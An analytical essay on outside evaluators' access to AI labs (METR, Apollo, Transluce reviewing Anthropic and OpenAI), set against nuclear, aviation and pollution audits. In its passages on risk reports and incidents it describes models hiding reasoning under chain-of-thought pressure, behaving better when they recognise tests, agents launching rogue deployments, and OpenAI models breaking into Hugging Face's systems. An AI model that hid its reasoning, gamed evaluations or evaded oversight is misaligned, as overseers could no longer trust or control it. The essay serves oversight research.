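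GAO described the inspectors at Davis-Besse as lacking knowledge and time. It did not accuse them of protecting FirstEnergy, so capture does not seem to explain what happened there. Moving inspectors between plants more often might make capture less likely, but it would have left the inspectors at Davis-Besse with even less experience of the plant.

### Observers in the cockpit

Airlines have tried to observe pilots' normal behaviour by removing the threat of punishment. On a check flight, an examiner can ground a pilot who performs badly, so pilots follow every procedure. In the 1990s the psychologist Robert Helmreich and colleagues at the University of Texas worked with airlines to develop an alternative, the Line Operations Safety Audit. A trained observer, often another pilot, sits behind the crew on a regular flight and records the crew's errors, difficulties such as bad weather, and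 how the crew handles both.

The airline and the pilots' union agree beforehand that the airline will not punish anyone for what the observer sees. Crews can refuse to take part, and the observer records no names. The forms go to a trusted third party, so managers see only combined results. Pilots and managers then check the data together, because an observer may have recorded as an error something the airline's procedures allowed.

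These audits typically find at least one error on most flights. In a 2000 *BMJ* article, Helmreich reported that 54% of the errors in one set of audits were violations, in which crews knowingly departed from a procedure. Only 2% of the violations had consequences, such as a further error or an unsafe position for the aircraft. Errors caused by a lack of skill or knowledge made up 5% of the total, but 69% of them had consequences. An airline that looked only at the number of errors would have concentrated on rule-breaking and might have neglected training. The violations still deserved attention, because crews that broke procedures were more likely to make other mistakes.

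Some pilots deliberately broke rules in front of the observer, which they would hardly have done if they were putting on a performance. The promise of no punishment therefore seems to have worked, at least in part, although crews may break even more rules when alone. The method helps an airline understand its own culture, but its main drawback for outsiders is that airlines usually keep the results private, so passengers cannot use them to compare airlines.

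An AI lab's staff might be similarly frank with an evaluator who promised not to identify them. Someone could then admit to filling in a launch checklist from memory. The evaluator might have to combine several teams' results so that people in small teams couldn't be identified.

### What made an observer's presence informative

The Gujarat trial provides the strongest evidence that an auditor's independence matters, but independence does not require money from outside the industry. In 2004 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission got about $546 million of its $626 million budget from fees on the companies it regulated. A nuclear plant cannot choose its inspector or refuse to pay after a bad report, whereas a plant in Gujarat could hire a more lenient auditor. Central payment alone would not have solved this problem if plants could still choose their auditors. An AI company could therefore pay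 for its own assessment without controlling the result if someone else chose the evaluators and the company could not withhold the money.

The evidence for rotating auditors is weaker. Gujarat's three-year limit on an auditor's time at one plant had not kept auditors honest. An auditor who had to leave a plant could use a reputation for leniency to find work at the next. Rotation can still show how much a finding depends on the inspector. Kandrac and Schlusche describe a study by Agarwal and colleagues of US banks that state and federal supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Banks took more corrective action when the stricter supervisor was in charge. If two evaluation teams visited the same lab a few months apart and reached very different conclusions, readers would have reason to be cautious about both reports.

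Unannounced inspections keep staff from preparing, but staff can still change their behavior once the inspector arrives. The hospital inspections were unannounced, yet care seems to have improved while they were under way. Unannounced inspections work best for checking things that staff cannot change quickly, such as the pollution leaving a chimney or last month's incident log, and are less useful for judging how people talk in a meeting.

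Protecting the people being observed can conflict with having the power to act on what they reveal. Pilots let observers see their errors because nobody would punish them for it, whereas plants in Gujarat reduced pollution because the regulator could punish them. The cockpit audits partly avoid this conflict by protecting individual pilots while leaving the airline responsible for fixing the problems. Evaluators at an AI lab could likewise leave engineers' names out of a report but state whether the company had fixed each fault by the next visit.

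Inspectors also need someone with authority to act on what they find. By 2004 the NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep on duty. In autumn 2001, worried about cracked tubes, it drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse by the end of December. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refuelling stop at the end of March, and the two sides settled on mid-February. GAO's consultants found serious flaws in the risk estimate the NRC used to justify the delay. Even that estimate, which they considered too low, exceeded the risk the agency normally accepted.

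## What reviewers given inside access to AI companies have found

Since 2025, outside evaluators have read AI companies' internal records, tested unreleased models and questioned staff. The evaluation nonprofit METR took part in every engagement described here, so readers have little chance to compare different evaluators' judgements. Researchers could make that comparison for US banks because state and federal supervisors took turns examining the same ones. METR's access has ranged from reading a single document to working at a company for eleven weeks.

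### How a follow-up question corrected a risk report

In summer 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot risk report about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company argued that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. A small METR team began checking the argument on 20 August and published its conclusions on 28 October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team read the unredacted report, a draft critique by a group inside Anthropic, sample data from alignment tests, and internal evidence behind an earlier ruling on Opus 4's abilities.

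METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. Evaluators read this text for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to leave them out without giving them up, which would make the text less useful as a warning.

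Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It told METR and revised parts of the report. METR would have had trouble finding the mistake if Anthropic had repeated its first answer, so the correction is good evidence that the staff involved wanted the report to be accurate. It also suggests that the company had vouched for an important fact about its training without checking it properly.

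METR had to take much of the rest on trust. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into each new model. It also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's, which is reassuring, but outsiders can infer little from it about what other employees would have said.

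METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety framework relating to sabotage. The lack of reports is hard to interpret, as it is for the companies that had no reported incidents in the AI Safety Index.

METR agreed that the risk was low, but raised three significant issues and nine minor ones. Readers could have raised many of these without private evidence. For example, Anthropic had argued that the model was easy to trick with malicious instructions, which suggested it was too unreliable for complex sabotage. METR replied that being easy to trick is almost no evidence of how reliable a model is on complex tasks. Private evidence mattered more for other judgments. METR took the possibility of hidden reasoning more seriously because it knew about the training pressure,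 and it accepted that the argument covered Opus 4.1 partly because of details that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of them before publication, so the public saw a stronger argument than the one Anthropic first sent to METR. A reader who judged Anthropic's reasoning by the published report would have given Anthropic some credit for METR's work.

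In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It noted some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

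### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also considered whether Opus 4.6 could automate research, which might make AI progress too fast to control. The model already had top scores on most of the company's tests of this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

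METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR began the review on 6 March and published it in May. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal critique of the report and a summary of conversations with some of the participants. The table sorts eight of METR's criticisms by the evidence they required.

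| Criticism | METR's rating | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| AI could speed up research dangerously while people still set its direction | Significant | Public report |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant | Public report |
| People are poor judges of how AI affects their own work | Significant | METR's published research |
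| Only 16 people took part | Minor | Public report |
| Anthropic went back to five people who had given less reassuring answers | Minor | Public system card |
| The most reassuring answer on offer was "less than 50%" | Significant | Private survey questions |
| The survey's title and wording might have encouraged low ratings | Minor | Private survey questions |
| One of the five people never directly answered the question | Significant | Private correspondence |

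A careful reader of public documents could have made five of these criticisms. The other three undermined the survey more. An employee who thought the model had a 40% chance of meeting the threshold would have ticked the same box as one who thought it had no chance. METR also found that Anthropic's summary had wrongly counted one participant's missing answer as a no. After the follow-up, 15 people had put the chance below 50%. Anthropic explained that the remaining participant had clearly been answering a different question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

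The follow-up is the best evidence about culture in these reviews. Like Lab B, Anthropic re-examined an unwelcome result. It went back only to the people whose answers implied a higher risk, and said they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. That may be true, but some of the eleven people who gave reassuring answers may also have misunderstood the question.

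METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed people hard to change their answers. Careful researchers also query surprising answers, so Anthropic's follow-up is only weak evidence of a bias towards reassurance. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic did the same in its next survey, now that METR has pointed it out.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. The private information helped persuade it but was not enough on its own. METR also relied heavily on its own tests of the model and on people having used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. Outsiders could see both for themselves. The absence of such reports is more informative than the clean record that misled NASA before *Challenger*, because a model that could do a researcher's whole job would probably have attracted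 attention. However, this kind of evidence arrives only after release, and companies also use unreleased models internally.

### A threshold that Anthropic had plausibly crossed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models that existed on 15 July, including some the company had not released. METR examined automated research again, with much better access than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

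METR had read a private version of the report. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The private version said this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's own indicators that research was moving 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

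The public wording wasn't false, since it matched the company's best estimate. But it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was, and readers needed both to judge whether a warning was due. The two documents suggest that staff discussed the uncertainty openly among themselves but that some of that openness was lost before publication, much as doubts about the shuttle were lost on their way up NASA's review. Anthropic did give METR the private version, though, which let METR compare it with the public one.

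Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's oversight body, had not requested an outside review of the August report. METR was therefore not involved at the Trust's request.

METR's reviews have drawn on very different amounts of evidence. For its September 2026 assessment of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to test the model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR's review of the automated research section of the same report, two weeks later, drew on eleven weeks of work at the company. Readers should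 check what evidence an outside review used before giving a lab credit for it.

### Four companies and their internal models

In a pilot in early 2026, METR assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally, whereas most system cards cover a single model that the public can use. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly the models were improving.

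METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers 16 February to 16 March. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on which non-public facts could be made public, and then wrote the public report. METR tested the internal models itself and combined the results with tests of public models, system cards and other published research.

The assessment concerned "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR organised the evidence by asking whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find and shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

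Outsiders could not have tested unreleased models themselves, so the access clearly added to what they could learn about the technology. They learned much less about how the four companies differ. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusion. A reader can't tell from the overall finding whether one company was much more careful than the rest.

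Participation in the pilot is weak evidence of a strong safety culture, because companies could leave without any public announcement. But staff at all four companies put considerable effort into a process with no established template, and METR thanked them for it.

### Eleven weeks of research on research speed

On 12 August 2026 METR began a longer assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it lasted until 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mainly for analysing data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

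The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on computing power, staffing and AI use. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR called the access "unprecedented" and listed measurements from several stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

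METR started from an index that combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. It plotted the scores over time and compared how fast they rose before and after October 2025. For unreleased models, an important date was the day most Anthropic employees got access. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

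Most of METR's team judged that, overall, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, which would mean that a year now brings about 16 months' or three years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result as development "around twice as quickly" as a year ago, so many readers may have come away more certain than METR was.

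The interviews helped METR interpret the numbers. One researcher recalled that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

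Each person could work 12 times as fast while the company improves its models only twice as fast. Suppose staff's own work takes up 55% of the time needed to improve a model, and waiting for training runs takes up the rest. Doing the staff's work 12 times as fast would cut the total time by only about half. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which fits its earlier doubts about asking employees how much AI helps them.

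METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration in research. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

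### What public evidence had already suggested about research speed

Outsiders had tried to estimate the effect before METR published. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, based an estimate on Anthropic's announcement that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa calculated that AI coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

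These estimates concern slightly different things, since a researcher's output can double without models improving twice as fast. Even so, informed outsiders had estimated between about 1.2 and more than 2, and METR's range was no narrower: after eleven weeks inside the company, it estimated 1.3 to 3. The access helped METR explain the acceleration and rule out some causes, but it did not establish how large the acceleration was.

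Including data on unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump and then carried on at its old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation less plausible. Mowshowitz also writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which, if true, means the result did not simply confirm their expectations.

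METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that its evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. His agreement is only modest support for those conclusions, because the company could gain or lose from a finding of fast progress, which may attract investors but worries regulators.

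A faster pace matters for culture because it leaves less time between models to follow up on a failed test. But METR measured how quickly the models were improving, which does not show whether Anthropic's safety work was keeping up.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI published a detailed technical report on the incident. METR and Redwood Research, which had worked on site for six days in July and August, published a separate detailed account.

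The investigators had much less time than the team at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues report that they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

OpenAI's own report set out improvements to its training, supervision, infrastructure and response to incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found these steps sensible but was disappointed that the company had reflected so little on its decisions and safety culture. The outside account revealed far more about the AI agents. METR described it as an investigation of their "behavior, reasoning and collaboration", so the people who had set up and supervised the tests were not its main subject.

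An outsider studying safety culture would want to know who approved the test environment, whether anyone objected, and how managers weighed any objection against the release schedule. The most direct evidence on these points is still the reported warning from two employees. METR and Redwood had a different task, little time and none of the powers of the presidential commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident.

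The outside account contains some indirect evidence about OpenAI's practice. Mowshowitz joked that if it had been fiction, readers would have complained that the humans were too blind to be believable, though that is easy to say with hindsight. Mowshowitz also relays Greenblatt's main conclusion, that nobody yet has good methods for overseeing large numbers of AI agents. If so, poor oversight alone does not distinguish OpenAI from a more careful lab. But a careful lab that knew it lacked such methods might have run fewer agents at once or restricted them more tightly.

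OpenAI's decision to let outsiders publish their own account counts in its favour. It could have published only its own report, and the public would then have known much less about what its agents had done. It could not have stayed completely silent, because it had already admitted the break-in and the victim was another company that could speak for itself.

### What the engagements reveal about safety culture

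These engagements assessed models, safeguards, arguments about risk and the speed of research, and none focused on a lab's safety culture. In its pilot with four companies, METR looked at whole organisations, but it examined what AI agents could do inside them and only incidentally how people made decisions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly describes the purpose of deeper access as helping evaluators understand the company's systems as well as the company does.

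Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments begin with three topics: how the company monitors its internal AI agents, how it restricts them, and how well its models are aligned. Culture is not on the list, but part of the first topic is closely related to it, because evaluators would check whether staff pass on monitoring alerts and review them properly. An evaluator who read the records would find out if engineers routinely dismissed alerts to keep a project moving.

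METR came closest to measuring a lab's priorities. Its eleven-week assessment of Anthropic was originally going to examine how the company divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. AI companies never have as much computing power as their researchers want, so the division would have shown what Anthropic was prepared to give up for safety. The measure would have been imperfect, because some safety work needs little computing and some research serves both purposes.

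The cancellation is a mildly bad sign. Anthropic knew its own figures, or could easily have found them, and would have had a reason to let METR confirm them if they were impressive. But the company treats information about computing power as commercially sensitive, and may have cancelled the check for that reason, whatever the figures were. Because METR disclosed the cancellation, outsiders can at least ask for the figures next time.

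Some of METR's advice also applies to everyday practice. In 2025 Anthropic supported its argument partly by saying it had found no concerning incidents of various kinds. METR replied that this would be more convincing if the company worked harder to gather and document incidents. The English hospitals that took few blood samples had the same problem. An evaluator who returned a year later could test how Anthropic responds to criticism by checking whether it had started keeping better records.

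Charnock and colleagues note that embedded testers have found weaknesses in internal oversight that published reports had not shown. According to METR, the first of these tests, at Anthropic, happened because an employee proposed it. A company that lets an employee invite an outsider to look for faults, and lets the outsider publish them, probably tolerates some bad news. But one employee's initiative may be better evidence about that person's team than about the whole company.

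Evaluators could learn more about culture without much extra access. METR, for example, could have used a few minutes of each interview about research speed to ask about the last time a safety concern delayed a model.

Most of the evidence from these engagements concerns Anthropic, because METR has published more reviews of its work than of any other company's. Outsiders now know that Anthropic miscounted a survey answer, corrected a claim about its training and worded an estimate more confidently in public than in private. They know few comparable details about Google or Meta. Anthropic may have more published faults only because outsiders have examined it most closely, not because it is the least careful of the three.

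## How the terms of access limit what can be concluded

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised outside evaluators much deeper access than most had received before. In the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could see how models develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

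Access like an employee's would suit someone studying safety culture, because employees see how their colleagues reach decisions as well as what they decide. But a recruiter and a safety engineer can open very different files, so each company could still choose which kind of employee's access to give.

Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies in the accord pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge while giving much narrower access. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI presented its first agreements with embedded assessors as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

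### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced those agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside models. The table shows what each of the four expected to do. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training in which a model learns from rewards.

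| Assessor | Subject | Main evidence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training and monitoring records, some researchers | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably monitoring later | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
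| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | One report, after redaction, with no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Problems in training that show up inside the model | Analysis of the model's internal workings | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

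Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks from early December, including the end-of-year holidays, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027. METR can look at only one training run, but it can set its own priorities within it.

The fullest account of the terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for a company worried about spies. OpenAI also chose all four assessors, much as polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. Mowshowitz considers all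 four good choices, but readers would still want to know whether OpenAI rejected any individual evaluator, and why.

Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which suggests it values its independence, but it could still have a reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but because Goodfire reports mainly to the researchers whose work it examines, outsiders can infer very little from a lack of published criticism.

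Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The refusals could be useful evidence about OpenAI's safety culture. For example, a refusal to show how staff handled a failed test would be harder to explain than a refusal to share a training method, which has an obvious commercial explanation.

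If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so its members can check whether the public version is misleading. Outsiders benefit from this only if the committee acts on any problems it finds.

### What staff tell an assessor

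According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo accepted an unusual rule that it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team rescored a failed test to keep a launch date, as Lab B did. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this, look for the change in the test records, or leave it out. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

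The rule makes sense for facts that leave a record. Engineers can misremember, so a dated test log is better evidence than a remark over lunch. A formal statement from OpenAI is also some evidence, because the company would be embarrassed if someone later proved it false.

The rule works much worse for attitudes. If three engineers say that nobody bothers to object to launches any more, Apollo is unlikely to find a document that proves it, and OpenAI has little reason to attest to it. But such remarks are among the best evidence an outsider can get about a lab's underlying assumptions.

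The rule could also make the published remarks unrepresentative of what staff said. Suppose staff make ten favourable remarks and ten unfavourable ones, none of which Apollo can prove independently. If OpenAI attests to nine of the favourable remarks and three of the unfavourable ones, 75% of the published remarks will be favourable, compared with half of those staff made. Apollo could reduce this problem by reporting that OpenAI had declined to attest to eight remarks, and could reduce it further by stating what those remarks were about.

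OpenAI also controls which employees the assessors can talk to freely. NPR reports that if someone who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who is not on the list therefore cannot raise a concern with Apollo without the company knowing about the contact. Few people are likely to try this so soon after OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who says the company objected to how he communicated with METR.

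One advantage of the list is that employees on it no longer have to guess which contacts with outsiders are acceptable, a problem Korbak and his two dismissed colleagues had complained about. Apollo may learn a lot from these employees about how training works. But if they all describe a culture in which people can object freely, their agreement is weaker evidence because OpenAI approved them.

### Results about models that only staff use

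Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. This restriction covers important evidence, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing at the time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

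Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests detect deception well in released models but poorly in the internal one. The public report could include only the first result. The Safety and Security Committee would see both, so the company's overseers could still act. But Transluce might have to avoid saying even in general terms that the tests work less well on newer models, since readers could easily infer that the claim was based on the internal model.

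OpenAI has legitimate reasons for the restriction, since competitors could use results about an unreleased model to learn what it can do and when to expect it. Those reasons are much weaker for a finding about how staff reacted when the model failed a test, because an assessor could describe the reaction without revealing the model's scores. Transluce describes the restriction as covering "results related to internal-only models", and it is unclear whether this includes how staff behaved.

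### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the pilots fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that "nobody has access to internal Slack". Von Arx argued that staff interviews matter because employees can point out what an outsider has missed. Korbak called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak has a personal dispute with OpenAI, but Transluce, which has none, also describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

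OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and ask the company for statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

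Both sides can be right, because they are describing access to different things. Deep access to a model's training records and private reasoning helps an assessor judge the model, but the assessor would learn more about whether engineers worry about a launch from the engineers' messages. OpenAI has given much more access to its models' records and reasoning than to its engineers' messages.

In early December one of the assessors, Apollo, publicly complained about the first kind too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" and was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks continued.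 Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to check.

Chen's answer is partly plausible. Apollo had planned to report on training first and on tests and internal use later, so starting narrowly would fit that plan. But in the November announcement, OpenAI promised "selected public and unreleased models" for the first stage alone, which is hard to reconcile with access to only part of one model's training. The talks were still under way on 5 December, and OpenAI may still widen the access. Until it does, outsiders should judge the pilot by what Apollo has received.

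The dispute matters because of what Apollo is trying to establish. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never tried to do so while staff were using it.
4. Someone would detect reasoning that led towards subversion.

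One clear counterexample would refute the third claim, but an assessor needs evidence about most of the model's internal use to support it. Narrow access can therefore reveal a problem but can do little to rule one out. Suppose a model misbehaved in one of ten stages of training, and an assessor could see one stage picked at random. The assessor would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. If a sound model always gave a clean result, that result would be only about 1.1 times as likely from a sound model as from this one, so it would be weak evidence of soundness. It would be weaker still if OpenAI, which knows more about each stage, chose the stage.

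Apollo's complaint also shows that one of its terms is working. It had insisted on "meta-transparency" rights, its name for the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without this right, readers might have assumed that a favourable report covered far more than Apollo had examined. Chen's irritation suggests that using the right can strain the relationship, so an assessor that depended more on OpenAI's goodwill might have kept quiet.

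### What Anthropic has agreed

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. A Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), adds that they can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It also says the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

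METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, communications with lawyers and information about model designs. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified.

These terms suit the study of culture much better than OpenAI's do. An employee who is uneasy about a launch can tell an evaluator at the next desk, apparently without needing the company's approval. METR can also assess Anthropic's practices, including how managers respond to bad news. But these are still only promises of access, and outsiders will learn more when METR asks for something embarrassing to Anthropic and reports how the company responds.

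Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting company Accenture. In September Anthropic and Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. That much money could train many evaluators, who are in short supply, but it also ties the evaluator to the company it evaluates. Accenture helps businesses and governments use AI, so it may have a commercial interest in Anthropic's models doing well. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

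Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluating its models. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests are useful for judging models, but they can't be applied to a one-time event such as a conversation about a delayed launch.

### How earlier terms affected what the public learned

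METR's pilot covered four companies. Participants could leave quietly, so the public cannot tell whether a fifth company began the pilot and dropped out.

A right to leave quietly can also influence an evaluator who wants the project to succeed. METR left out some weakly supported criticisms, which is normally good practice, but the effect on readers depends on whether METR was equally strict about flattering claims. If it was stricter about criticism, the report made the companies look slightly better than the evidence did. Either way, readers should not treat the lack of criticism of one company as evidence in its favour.

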